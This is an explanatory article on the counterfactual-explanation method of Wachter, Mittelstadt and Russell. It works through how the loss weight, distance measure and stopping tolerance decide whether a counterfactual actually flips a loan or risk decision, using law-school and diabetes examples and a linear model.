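# Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's counterfactual explanations: how the loss weight and the tolerance decide whether the decision flips

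## What a counterfactual explanation is and when it counts as valid

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision is a statement of how the input would have to differ for the model to give another, specified output. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that organisations give these explanations to the people affected by their automated decisions. They wrote during a dispute over whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation creates a right to an explanation. In their view, an explanation should help a person understand a decision, contest it, or see what to change to get a different one. In their first example, a lender refused an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 but would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000.

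The 2017 method finds the £45,000 figure by a numerical search, and whoever runs the search chooses several settings that affect where it ends. With some settings, it ends at an income at which the lender would still refuse.

### What makes the loan sentence true

A model, for this purpose, is a function *f* that takes a list of numbers describing the applicant (the features: income, debts, years in the present job) and returns a score. The lender turns the score into a decision by means of a decision threshold, the score at which the answer changes. Suppose that the score is the probability that the applicant will repay, and that the lender grants the loan at 0.5 or above. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that with this applicant's other features fixed the probability depends on income *x*, in thousands of pounds, as

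*f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* − 45)/10)).

An income of £30,000 then gives 0.18 and a refusal, and £45,000 gives exactly 0.5 and a loan.

Wachter and colleagues' general form for an explanation requires all other variables to stay constant. The "if" part of the explanation therefore picks out a single input, and evaluating the model once on that input shows whether the explanation is true. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) later formalised this in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*. They started from the philosopher David Lewis's account, on which "if A had been so, B would have been so" is true when, among the possible worlds where A holds, B holds in those most like ours. In their version, the worlds are the possible inputs, likeness is a distance between inputs, and the model's output determines whether B holds.

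A counterfactual explanation describes the model and may be wrong about the world. A footnote in the 2017 paper gives the example of someone who thinks Capricorns are more trustworthy than other people. If a Capricorn acquaintance had a different star sign, this person would trust them less. That counterfactual is true of the believer even if star signs have no bearing on trustworthiness.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises a standard worry about using counterfactuals in this field, which is that their truth can depend on which possible worlds count as close. This is mostly not a problem for statements about a model, because the constancy condition leaves only one world to consider. But someone must still choose which true counterfactual to give. "If your income had been £60,000, you would have been offered a loan" is just as true as the sentence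 about £45,000, and distance is used to pick one of the many true statements. The choice affects what the applicant learns. Asher and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman earning €50,000 that she would have got her loan on €100,000. This may be true, but it may also be true that a man would have got the loan on her present salary.

### Validity and distance

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives it the desired decision. In the loan example, £45,000 is valid and £44,000 is not. For a set of inputs, *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a survey by Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), defines validity as the fraction of generated counterfactuals that have the desired class.

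This is a modest requirement. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, call it Weak Validity: the class must change when the new values are put into the original input and the rest is left alone. Their Strong Validity would require every input containing the new values to fall outside the old class, so £45,000 would have to be enough for every applicant, however deep in debt. They prove that no method can satisfy Strong Validity if it must also answer every query and mention only values that differ from the person's own. The loan sentence applies to one applicant, and someone else on £45,000 may well be refused.

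Distance, or cost, is how far the counterfactual lies from the original input under a chosen measure. It matters because a person who acts on the counterfactual has to make that change. In Verma and colleagues' example, Alice needs $10,000 more income to get a mortgage. An extra $50,000 would also get her the mortgage, but it would be poor advice because it is far more than she needs. If only income changes, distance can be measured in dollars. With several features, someone has to decide how many dollars of income equal one year in a job, and different answers can give different "closest" counterfactuals.

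Minimising distance can conflict with validity. The original input has distance zero but is never valid, because the model has already given it the unwanted decision. Amgoud and Cooper derive this from Weak Validity, which forbids explanations that leave the class unchanged. A very small change also fails if it doesn't reach the decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where the decision changes. *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (2025) defines an input's geometric margin as its distance from this boundary. Every input closer to the original than that gets the same decision. If only the loan applicant's income may vary, the margin is £15,000, so a search that stops after a change of £14,000 returns an input that still gets the unwanted decision.

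*Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) varies the weights on validity and cost across three common datasets (Adult, COMPAS and HELOC). A heavier weight on cost brought the counterfactuals closer to the original inputs but typically flipped fewer decisions. A heavier weight on validity flipped more decisions, usually with counterfactuals farther from the original inputs.

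A valid counterfactual always exists if the model gives each of its classes to at least one input, as Amgoud and Cooper assume, though that counterfactual may be far from the original input. So when a search returns an invalid counterfactual, the cause is the search or its settings, unless the user has ruled out the inputs that would have worked.

### Searching by gradient descent

Gradient descent is the usual way of training a neural network. A loss function measures how bad the present state of affairs is; its gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest; the program takes a small step the other way and repeats. In training, the data stay fixed and the model's internal weights move. A counterfactual search turns this round. The model stays fixed, and the input moves:

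*x*′ ← *x*′ − η ∇*L*(*x*′).

Here *x*′ is the candidate counterfactual, *L* is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which scales each step. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that the user chooses rather than one the program computes from the data.

The loss of 2017 adds a prediction term to a distance term:

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The first term is large when the model's output is far from the target *y*′, the desired score or probability. The second is large when *x*′ is far from the original input *x*. Raising λ, the prediction weight, favours validity.

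Most software puts the weight on the other term. Dividing the whole loss by λ leaves its minimum where it was and gives

(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + μ*d*(*x*, *x*′), with μ = 1/λ.

Raising the distance weight μ favours closeness. The two forms have the same minimum but different gradients, so at the same learning rate a plain gradient step on the first is λ times as long. Software usually writes μ as λ too. Seldon's *Counterfactual Instances*, the documentation for a counterfactual program in the Alibi library, does so, while Verma and colleagues keep λ on the prediction term. The advice to "raise λ" therefore means opposite things in the two sources, and a λ of 0.1 in Seldon's formula is equivalent to a λ of 10 in the 2017 formula. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) uses a third scale, on which λ runs from 0, which favours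 validity, to 1, which favours low cost. Below, unless flagged otherwise, λ multiplies the prediction term and μ the distance term, whatever letter the source uses.

The phrase "without opening the black box" refers to what the recipient of an explanation needs to know. A black box is a model whose workings are hidden or too complicated to follow, and the applicant can use the sentence about £45,000 without understanding any of the model's internal logic. The program that produces the sentence needs more information about the model. Wachter and colleagues say that efficient computation depends on modern models being differentiable, and Verma and colleagues accordingly list the 2017 method among those that need access to gradients.

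Someone who can only send inputs and read off probabilities can still estimate the gradient. Seldon's program can nudge each feature slightly and divide the change in predicted probability by the size of the nudge. This would not work on a system that returned only "yes" or "no", since a small nudge would nearly always leave the answer unchanged and the estimate would be zero. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, think it unlikely that an organisation would give outsiders its model's parameters, or even unlimited queries. In practice, then, the lender would probably run the search and choose the settings.

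### Near the target, over the threshold, and in the applicant's life

Discussions of these methods often treat three questions as one: whether the model's output comes near the target, whether the decision flips, and whether the decision would flip if the person did what the explanation suggests.

The first two can differ because a search needs a rule for when to stop. One common rule is to accept any result whose output lies within a set distance of the target, called the tolerance. For example, the target might be 0.5, the lender's threshold, with a tolerance of 0.05.

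| Income | Probability of repayment | Within tolerance of the target? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 0.18 | no | refused |
| £43,000 | 0.45 | yes | refused |
| £45,000 | 0.50 | yes | granted |
| £50,000 | 0.62 | no | granted |

The search accepts £43,000, even though the applicant would still be refused the loan, and rejects £50,000, which would be enough to get it. The user can ensure that every accepted result gets the loan by setting the target past the threshold by more than the tolerance. For example, a target of 0.6 with the same tolerance allows only probabilities from 0.55 to 0.65, all of which mean a loan.

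Another rule requires the output to pass the threshold by a set amount, called the stopping margin, before the search stops. A margin of 0.05 requires a probability of 0.55, and so an income of just over £47,000, whereas a tolerance of 0.05 would let the search stop at £43,000. The two are easy to confuse in a list of settings.

Recourse is the change that a person is advised to make to get a different decision. In their survey, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish asking what profile would have led to the loan from asking what actions would have led to that profile. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a thesis, still makes the same distinction, between explaining a refusal and recommending what to do about it.

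An example from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, shows why an explanation can be poor advice. A bank lends when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000. Raising the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000 would bring the score to exactly $225,000. These two counterfactuals are valid only if the bank accepts a score equal to the threshold, and a stopping margin would remove that doubt. But people in this example save 30 per cent of what they earn, so a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough to reach $225,000. The $25,000 raise in the first counterfactual is therefore two and a half times what the applicant needs.

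Side effects can also cause a worse problem by keeping the decision from changing. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, consider a lender that looks at income and length of employment. An applicant who takes a better-paid job resets their length of employment, so they may reach the income given in the explanation and still be rejected. The explanation was valid because the lender would have approved someone with the higher income and the same length of employment, but changing jobs alters both. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera prove that, in general, acting on a counterfactual is guaranteed to work only if the features the person changes have no effect on any others.

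Wachter and colleagues knew that they were treating features as independent, and defended this by noting that a counterfactual can be used to check the lender's records for mistakes. If the applicant earned £45,000 all along, correcting the file changes only the income, exactly as the counterfactual describes. Validity at the counterfactual is enough for that purpose, but not for an applicant who means to raise their income to £45,000.

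Leofante and colleagues distinguish the validity of the counterfactual from recourse validity, which is whether the advised change flips the decision when applied to the person's true data. They are concerned with missing values that somebody has estimated. Suppose the lender's file shows an estimated income of £33,000, but the true figure is £30,000. The search correctly finds that an income of £45,000 would flip the decision, so the lender advises a raise of £12,000. That raise brings the applicant's true income to only £42,000, and the lender refuses the loan again.

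## The 2017 method and its tests on law-school grades and diabetes risk

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, was about to take effect when Wachter and colleagues wrote. Its Articles 13 to 15 oblige an organisation that makes automated decisions to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 22 lets people contest decisions that a machine made alone. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which is not legally binding. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, Goodman and Flaxman found a right to an explanation in the GDPR, Wachter did not, and Selbst and Powles thought the question badly framed because the various rights together required explanation in practice.

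Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals as a way round this dispute. On their reading, an organisation could meet Articles 13 and 14 with a general overview of its processing, which would do little to help a person understand a particular refusal, contest it or get a different answer next time. Describing the model's internal logic would hardly help either, since the networks of the day could have more than ten million parameters, and companies had trade secrets to protect. A counterfactual avoids both difficulties. They wanted organisations to give one for every decision, favourable or not, even where the law didn't require it.

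Their premise that the GDPR contains no binding right to an explanation no longer holds. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15 when it ruled in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The case concerned a woman who was denied a phone contract of €10 a month because of her automated credit score. The Court added that the Austrian court hearing her case could find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

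That is close to a description of a counterfactual explanation, and Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, read it that way. They also warn that if only the scoring company can run the model, it can pick the counterfactuals that make its decisions look best, and a consumer would have trouble noticing. An invalid counterfactual is a cruder failure, but it would also be hard to notice without access to the model.

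### Equation 2 and the loop around it

Wachter and colleagues adapt the objective that developers minimise in training. The target *y*′ replaces the known label, and the distance replaces the usual penalty on extreme weights. The result is the paper's Equation 2:

arg min over *x*′, max over λ, of  λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

"Arg min over *x*′" means the input *x*′ at which the expression is smallest, not the smallest value itself. The expression is the 2017 loss, which is the sum of the prediction term and the distance term. The prediction term squares the gap between score and target, so a score above the target raises the loss as much as a score equally far below it.

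The maximum over λ turns this from a compromise into a strict requirement. Each candidate is judged by the largest value the expression can reach as λ varies. If the candidate's score misses the target even slightly, the expression grows without limit as λ increases. For example, a gap of 0.05 squared is 0.0025, so the prediction term is 2.5 when λ is 1,000 and 2,500 when λ is a million. If the score equals the target, the prediction term is zero whatever λ is, and only the distance remains. Taken literally, Equation 2 therefore selects the closest input among those whose score is exactly *y*′.

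No program can raise λ to infinity, so the authors approximate the maximum with a loop:

1. Start from random values of *x*′ and some value of λ.
2. Minimise the loss over *x*′ with λ held fixed.
3. If the result is not yet "sufficiently close", raise λ and minimise again.
4. Repeat the whole run from other random values and keep the best *x*′.

Raising λ is necessary because at any fixed value the distance term holds the search back from the target.

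Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell minimise the loss with ADAM, a form of gradient descent that sets the step for each feature from the recent history of that feature's gradient. They report that any optimiser able to train the model seems to work equally well. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant barely alters ADAM's steps, so the 2017 loss and the version with μ on the distance term behave almost alike, although they differ in step length under plain gradient descent.

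The random restarts guard against local minima. A neural network's score can rise and fall many times across the space of inputs, so a search may settle at a point that is better than any nearby but worse than one farther away. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the different minima can also serve as alternative explanations for the same person.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell give no starting value for λ, no schedule for raising it and no number for "sufficiently close". Anyone who implements the method has to supply these and decide how long ADAM runs at each value of λ, whether each round begins where the last one ended, and how many restarts to make. Of these choices, the tolerance affects validity most directly. Equation 2 allows an implementer to make it one-sided, so that the search accepts only scores on the desired side of the threshold, but nothing in the equation suggests doing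 so.

An implementer told to "keep the best" result must still decide what "best" means. Suppose that two restarts for the loan applicant on £30,000 have ended at £43,000, where the model gives a probability of 0.45, and at £45,000, where it gives 0.50. If every £5,000 of change counts as one unit of distance, the results are 2.6 and 3 units away. With λ at 100, their losses are about 2.85 and 3.00, so a program that keeps the lower loss returns £43,000, at which the lender still refuses the loan. With λ at 200, the losses are about 3.10 and 3.00, and the program returns £45,000. An implementer who first discards the results that don't flip the decision, then keeps the closest one left, gets £45,000 with either λ.

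### The distance: absolute changes divided by the median absolute deviation

Equation 2 also does not specify the distance function. The choice matters in practice because Wachter and colleagues took their optimisation techniques from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. That work tends to favour small changes to many variables at once, but a person reading an explanation is better served by a change to one or two.

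The distance they settled on divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much the feature varies from person to person. For feature *k*,

MAD*ₖ* = median over all people *j* of | *xⱼₖ* − *mₖ* |,

where *mₖ* is the median of the feature. The distance adds up the scaled changes:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ*ₖ* | *xₖ* − *x*′*ₖ* | / MAD*ₖ*.

A sum of absolute changes like this is an L1 distance. It is also called Manhattan distance, because a walker on Manhattan's street grid has to cover the blocks east and the blocks north separately.

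If five past loan applicants have incomes of £25,000, £30,000, £35,000, £40,000 and £90,000, the median is £35,000. The incomes lie £10,000, £5,000, £0, £5,000 and £55,000 from it, and the median of those gaps is £5,000, which is the median absolute deviation (MAD). If the same people have spent 1, 2, 4, 6 and 12 years in their jobs, the median is 4 years, the gaps are 3, 2, 0, 2 and 8 years, and the MAD is 2 years. So £5,000 of income counts as much as two years in a job, and a raise of £15,000 has a distance of 3.

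The one high earner has little influence on the MAD. If that person earned £900,000, the MAD would still be £5,000, but the standard deviation, the more common measure of spread, would jump from about £24,000 to about £347,000. Dividing by the standard deviation would then make almost any raise look tiny.

The L1 form keeps the number of changed features low. Each further unit of change adds the same amount to the distance, however far the feature has already moved, so the distance is smallest when the whole change goes into the feature that raises the score most per unit. Suppose that an applicant is 6 points short of a loan, and that one unit of distance is either £5,000 of income, which adds 2 points, or two years in the job, which add 1. Income alone makes up the 6 points at a distance of 3, and years alone at a distance of 6. Any mixture falls in between, so the closest counterfactual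 raises income by £15,000 and leaves years in the job unchanged.

If the distance adds up squared changes instead, the first unit of change in a feature adds 1, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5, so spreading the change across features can give a smaller distance. Raising income by three units gives a distance of 9, while raising income by 2.4 units and job tenure by 1.2 units also closes the gap and gives a distance of only 7.2. The applicant would learn that they need £12,000 more income and another 2.4 years in the job. Real models are seldom linear, and the most effective feature can change as the inputs change, so an L1 search on a neural network sometimes alters two or more features.

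### First-year grades at law school

In the first test, Wachter and colleagues used a dataset of law students to train a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. It predicted a student's first-year grades from three inputs: race, grade-point average (GPA) before law school, and score on the entrance exam, the LSAT. (They report 941 weights, which fits three hidden layers of that size; two would have 521.) The predictions are scaled so that 0 is the average student. For each student, they searched for the change to the inputs that would bring the prediction to 0. The network predicts a score and makes no decision, so this test has no decision threshold.

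Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell compared three distances on the same five students: plain Euclidean distance, Euclidean distance adjusted for each feature's spread, and MAD-weighted L1 distance. An earlier version of the paper shows the effect of plain Euclidean distance on four students, all with race coded 0.

| Predicted score | Original LSAT and GPA | Race after an unrestricted search (plain Euclidean) | LSAT and GPA with race clamped (plain Euclidean) | LSAT and GPA with race clamped (scaled by standard deviation) |
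|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.19 | 30.5 and 3.3 | −0.65 | 31.2 and 4.4 | 33.0 and 3.3 |
| 0.26 | 36 and 3.9 | 2.02 | 38.2 and 1.2 | 32.3 and 3.8 |
| 0.11 | 36 and 2.6 | 0.49 | 35.4 and 1.8 | 34.1 and 2.6 |
| 0.11 | 36 and 2.7 | 0.53 | 35.4 and 1.8 | 34.0 and 2.7 |

Race is coded as either 0 or 1 in these data, but gradient descent treats it as continuous, so the unrestricted search returned invalid values such as −0.65 and 2.02. Capping the variable between 0 and 1 would rule those out but still allow 0.49. Wachter and colleagues instead clamped it, running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept whichever counterfactual was closer to the student.

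Clamping did not fix a second oddity, the very large changes in GPA. The plain Euclidean distance treats one point of GPA the same as one point on the LSAT, although GPA covers a much smaller range, so a drop in GPA from 3.9 to 1.2 counts as a modest change. The authors then changed only the distance, dividing each feature by its standard deviation. GPA now barely moved, and nearly all the change was in the LSAT score. For the student predicted at −0.19, the main recommendation went from a GPA 1.1 points higher to an LSAT score 2.5 points higher.

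With the MAD-weighted L1 distance, GPA stayed exactly where it was for all five students in the published version:

| Predicted score | GPA | Original LSAT | Original race | LSAT and race, unrestricted | LSAT and race, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 3.1 | 39.0 | 0 | 35.0 and 0.1 | 34.0 and 0 |
| 0.54 | 3.7 | 48.0 | 0 | 33.5 and 0.0 | 32.4 and 0 |
| −0.77 | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 | 34.4 and 0.1 | 33.5 and 0 |
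| −0.83 | 2.4 | 28.5 | 1 | 39.3 and 0.2 | 35.8 and 0 |
| −0.57 | 2.7 | 18.3 | 0 | 35.8 and 0.1 | 34.9 and 0 |

Two of the students started above the target, so their counterfactuals describe how to do worse. The student predicted at 0.54 would drop to average with an LSAT score of 32.4 instead of 48. This happens because the squared prediction term is equally large for scores the same distance above and below the target. Such a result can help someone understand what their good prediction depends on. But if the school had admitted everyone predicted at 0 or above, these two would already have been admitted, and a search aimed at that threshold would only have moved them down to it.

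The table lists predicted scores only for the original data. In their sentences describing the clamped results, Wachter and colleagues write that each student "would have an average predicted score (0)", without giving decimals. As GPA falls from 3.7 to 2.4 across the five students, the clamped LSAT score rises almost linearly from 32.4 to 35.8. We would expect this pattern if all five searches ended at about the same prediction, so this rough check suggests that the clamped results are sound.

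For the student with an LSAT score of 18.3, the unrestricted search returned an LSAT score of 35.8 with race at 0.1, while the clamped search returned 34.9 with race still at 0. The clamped answer is closer to the student on both features, and the unrestricted search could have returned it. Either the unrestricted search missed a closer counterfactual, or the two answers have different predicted scores. A reader cannot tell which without those predicted scores.

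For the two Black students, whose race was coded 1, the clamped counterfactuals changed race as well as the exam score. One of the explanations begins "If your LSAT was 33.5, and you were 'white'". Wachter and colleagues take this to show that the model's output depends on race, which the law often protects. The student cannot act on that information but could use it to contest a decision. White students would not have learned this, because their clamped counterfactuals left race unchanged, as did those of all four students in the earlier version. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistics to be better than explanations of individual decisions for uncovering systematic bias.

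The method also has a gap when more than half of a group share one value of a feature coded 0 or 1. The median is then that value, most people are at zero distance from it, and the MAD is zero. Dividing by zero would make the penalty for changing race infinite, so the search would never change it. Since the search did change race for both Black students, the program must have given race some other weight, unless the group was split exactly in half. Wachter and colleagues do not state what weight they used. With a heavy enough weight, the run that kept race at 1 would have counted as the closer one for these two students, and their explanations would have included only the exam.

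### Diabetes risk

The second test is closer to a decision. Using a database on women of Pima heritage, Wachter and colleagues trained a similar network to predict a risk of diabetes between 0 and 1 from eight inputs, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They then looked for the change in each woman's inputs that would give her a predicted risk of 0.5. They again measured distance with the MAD-weighted L1 norm, and they kept every variable within the range seen in the training data.

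Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell report the results for three women. The first would have a score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a glucose test were 154.3. The second would have the same score with an insulin level of 169.5. The third would have that score with a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5.

If a clinic treats a risk of 0.5 or more as high, the target in this test is the same as the decision threshold, and a score of 0.51 counts as high risk. That score flips the decision for a woman who started at 0.3, so her counterfactual is valid, but a woman who started at 0.8 would still be at high risk. Wachter and colleagues report these women's scores at the counterfactual but not their starting scores or original insulin levels.

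They do compare the sentences to a doctor's warning that a body mass index above 40 brings a greater risk of ill-health, and a warning would suit women who started at low risk. But the mathematics of the loss suggests that the women started at high risk. Suppose that a woman started at 0.3 and the search ended at 0.51. Since a network's output changes continuously, some input on the straight line between her real data and the counterfactual must have a risk of exactly 0.5. That input is closer to her real data and on target, so its loss is lower. A search that minimised the loss would therefore never finish past the target. If these three searches reached the minimum, all three women started above 0.5 and would have stayed at high risk. If the searches stopped a little early, the women could have started on either side.

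All three printed sentences can still be true, because each gives the score the search reached, not the one it aimed for. This fits the paper's formal definition of a counterfactual explanation, in which one score is returned instead of another and no decision is mentioned. The paper's loan example does mention a decision, so a score that just missed the target would make its sentence false. A clinic that rewrote "you would have a score of 0.51" as "you would no longer be at high risk" would misinform the woman who started at 0.8.

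The 0.51 is also the best clue to what Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell accepted as close enough. Allowing for rounding, the three results missed the target by between 0.005 and 0.015. Even with this fairly tight tolerance, it is uncertain whether the decision flips.

### The reply on independent features

Insulin and glucose are related, as are age and number of pregnancies. Wachter and colleagues defend treating such features as independent partly on the grounds that counterfactuals can be used to find mistakes in a person's file.

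They add a statistical argument for the L1 distance in that setting. Suppose that errors in different entries are independent and that each follows a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero and fairly heavy tails. The probability of a set of errors δ₁, δ₂, … is then proportional to

exp(−Σ*ₖ* |δ*ₖ*| / *bₖ*),

where *bₖ* is the typical size of an error in entry *k*. Making the sum as small as possible makes the probability as large as possible. Among all the corrections that would change the result, the one at the smallest weighted L1 distance is therefore the likeliest. This is a good reason to use an L1 distance, though a weaker one for weighting it by the MAD. The MAD measures how much incomes differ between people, and a clerk's typing errors need not grow in proportion to that.

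A causal model would have to set out how pregnancies, age and body mass index affect one another, and the organisation would then have to explain it to a lay reader. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell consider this extremely challenging and possibly irrelevant. They grant that counterfactuals from an accurate causal model might help experts, such as doctors deciding which treatment would take a patient out of a risk group, but say they want to see how far one can get with minimal assumptions.

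This is a good defence of auditing. It is a weaker defence of using counterfactuals to tell people what to change, because people take time to act and their other data change in the meantime. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who starts following her counterfactual and assumes that it will still hold when she is two years older. With a complex model it may not, even if she does exactly what the explanation described and nothing else changes except her age.

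## A linear model worked through: where the search stops and why

The three diabetes searches had a target risk of 0.5 and ended at 0.51. A search can miss like this even if it runs to convergence. With a linear model, the 2017 loss is simple enough to minimise by hand, and the exact minimum misses the target.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

*f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*.

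Here *f*(*x*) is a score that can take any value, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The lender grants the loan at a score of 0 or above. Logistic regression, common in credit scoring, turns such a score into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. Let *s* be the target score (*y*′ in the 2017 paper), and let *m* = *s* − *f*(*x*) be the gap between the target and the applicant's current score. The algebra is simplest if the distance is the sum of the squared changes, the squared Euclidean distance.

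### The shortfall

Write δ for the change to the input. It raises the score by *w*·δ, so the loss is

λ(*w*·δ − *m*)² + ‖δ‖²,

where ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of δ. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

2λ(*w*·δ − *m*)*w* + 2δ = 0.

Let *r* = *m* − *w*·δ be the shortfall, the amount by which the final score misses the target. The equation then becomes δ = λ*rw*, so the search changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Taking the product of both sides with *w* gives *w*·δ = λ*rW*, where *W* = ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Since *w*·δ also equals *m* − *r*,

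*r* = *m* / (1 + λ*W*), or equally *r* = μ*m* / (μ + *W*).

Suppose the model has two features, each with a weight of 1, so *W* = 2. The applicant scores −1, and the target and the threshold are both 0. Raising each feature by 0.5 would reach the target.

| λ | Change to each feature | Final score | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | −0.333 | 0.417 | refused |
| 10 | 0.476 | −0.048 | 0.488 | refused |
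| 100 | 0.498 | −0.005 | 0.499 | refused |

The shortfall is positive at every finite λ, so the decision never flips. At λ = 100, a program that rounds probabilities to two decimals would print 0.50 for an input the lender refuses.

The formula also shows that the effect of a given λ depends on the units of the features. In the loan example from the start, the score behind the probability is (*x* − 45)/10, where *x* is income in thousands of pounds. The weight on income is therefore 0.1 and *W* is 0.01. A search with λ = 10 closes only an eleventh of the £15,000 gap and ends at about £31,400. If the lender records income in tens of thousands instead, the weight is 1, and the same λ closes ten elevenths of the gap and ends at about £43,600. Dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, as Wachter and colleagues did, removes this dependence on units.

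### Why no finite λ is enough

Equation 2 avoids the shortfall because it takes the maximum over λ separately for each candidate input, and that maximum is infinite for any candidate whose output misses the target. University of Washington notes on optimisation use the same step to prove a standard theorem about constrained problems.

The loop that approximates Equation 2 works in the opposite order, fixing λ first and then searching for the input that minimizes the loss. For the applicant in the table, the input exactly on target has a loss of 0.5 whatever λ is, because its prediction term is zero and its distance is 0.5² + 0.5². Stopping short of the target always gives a slightly lower loss, with a minimum of 0.476 at λ = 10 and 0.498 at λ = 100.

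Stopping short of the target gives a lower total loss because the squared prediction term is flat at its lowest point. When the shortfall is *r*, raising the score reduces the prediction term at a rate of 2λ*r* per point, which falls to zero as the search nears the target. Raising the score also increases the distance term at a rate of 2(*m* − *r*)/*W* per point, which is close to 1 for this applicant near the target. With λ at 100 and a shortfall of 0.001, the prediction term would fall at a rate of 0.2 while the distance term rose at a rate of about 1, so the search moves back.

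In optimisation, this procedure is called the quadratic penalty method. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Jorge Nocedal and Stephen Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization*, describes it as replacing a constraint with a multiple of its squared violation. In a counterfactual search, the distance is the quantity to minimise and *f*(*x*′) = *s* is the constraint. According to the chapter, the minimum of the penalised function generally differs from the true solution at any positive penalty weight. Its first example is to find the point on a circle where the sum of the two coordinates is smallest. The answer is (−1, −1), but a penalty weight of 1 gives a point near (−1.1, −1.1), which is off the circle. A weight of 10 gives a much closer point.

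The chapter also proves that if the weight grows without bound and every round finds the exact global minimum, any point the results converge to solves the original problem. This supports the 2017 loop, but a program has to stop after finitely many rounds. With the target on the threshold, the lender would refuse every input the loop produces for the applicant above and would grant the loan only at the limit.

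Very large weights make the search harder. In the linear example, the loss curves 1 + λ*W* times as sharply along *w* as across it, which is 201 times at λ = 100. Plain gradient descent then diverges unless the learning rate is below about 0.005. At that rate, a needless change left over from a random start (say, one feature up and the other down by the same amount) shrinks by only 1 per cent per step. ADAM, which adjusts its own step sizes, has no such simple limit. Nocedal and Wright suggest starting each round near the last result and choosing the increase in weight by how hard the last round was, for instance multiplying the weight by 1.5 if that round took a lot of computation, or by 10 if it took little.

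Another fix is to penalise the size of the miss instead of its square. The slope of λ|*f*(*x*′) − *s*| stays at λ all the way to the target, so in the linear example any λ above 2*m*/*W* = 1 brings the search exactly to the target. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* gives a general version of this result for what it calls exact penalties. The drawback is a kink at the target, where ordinary gradient descent tends to step back and forth. And if the target is the threshold, the search still stops on the threshold without crossing it.

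### Aiming past the threshold

A simpler remedy is to keep the squared term and move the target. Let the applicant's score be −*a*, the threshold 0 and the target *s* > 0, so that the gap is *a* + *s*. Subtracting the shortfall from the target gives a final score of

*s* − μ(*a* + *s*)/(μ + *W*) = (*sW* − μ*a*)/(μ + *W*).

The decision flips if this is at least zero, which requires

μ ≤ *sW*/*a*.

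For the applicant at −1, with *W* = 2 and a target of 0.5, the condition is μ ≤ 1, which means λ ≥ 1. The search ends on the threshold at λ = 1 and at 0.43 when λ = 10.

The second result is safely valid, but it raises each of the applicant's features by 0.71 when 0.5 would be enough, an excess of 43 per cent. Lowering the target or raising μ would reduce the excess but might stop the decision from flipping.

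The condition also depends on *a*, so a setting that works for one applicant can fail for the next. With μ = 1 and the target still at 0.5, an applicant who starts at −0.5 ends at 0.17 and gets the loan, while one who starts at −2 ends at −0.33 and doesn't. If a lender used these settings for everyone, the validity it measured would be the share of refused applicants with scores between −1 and 0. A different group of applicants would give a different figure for the same model and settings. The counterfactual program in the Alibi library searches for a separate weight for each input.

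### Target minus tolerance

Lecture slides from the Politecnico di Torino (2024), based on Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe a search that starts with a low λ and raises it while |*f*(*x*′) − *y*′| is greater than a tolerance ε. Each round starts from the previous round's counterfactual.

The program therefore accepts any score from *s* − ε to *s* + ε. If the applicant wants a higher score and the threshold is *t*, acceptance guarantees a flip only if the lowest of these scores is good enough:

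*s* − ε ≥ *t*.

If the person wants a lower score, the highest accepted score, *s* + ε, must be below the threshold. A clinic that treats a diabetes risk of 0.5 or more as high and allows a tolerance of 0.015 would have to set its target *s* below 0.485.

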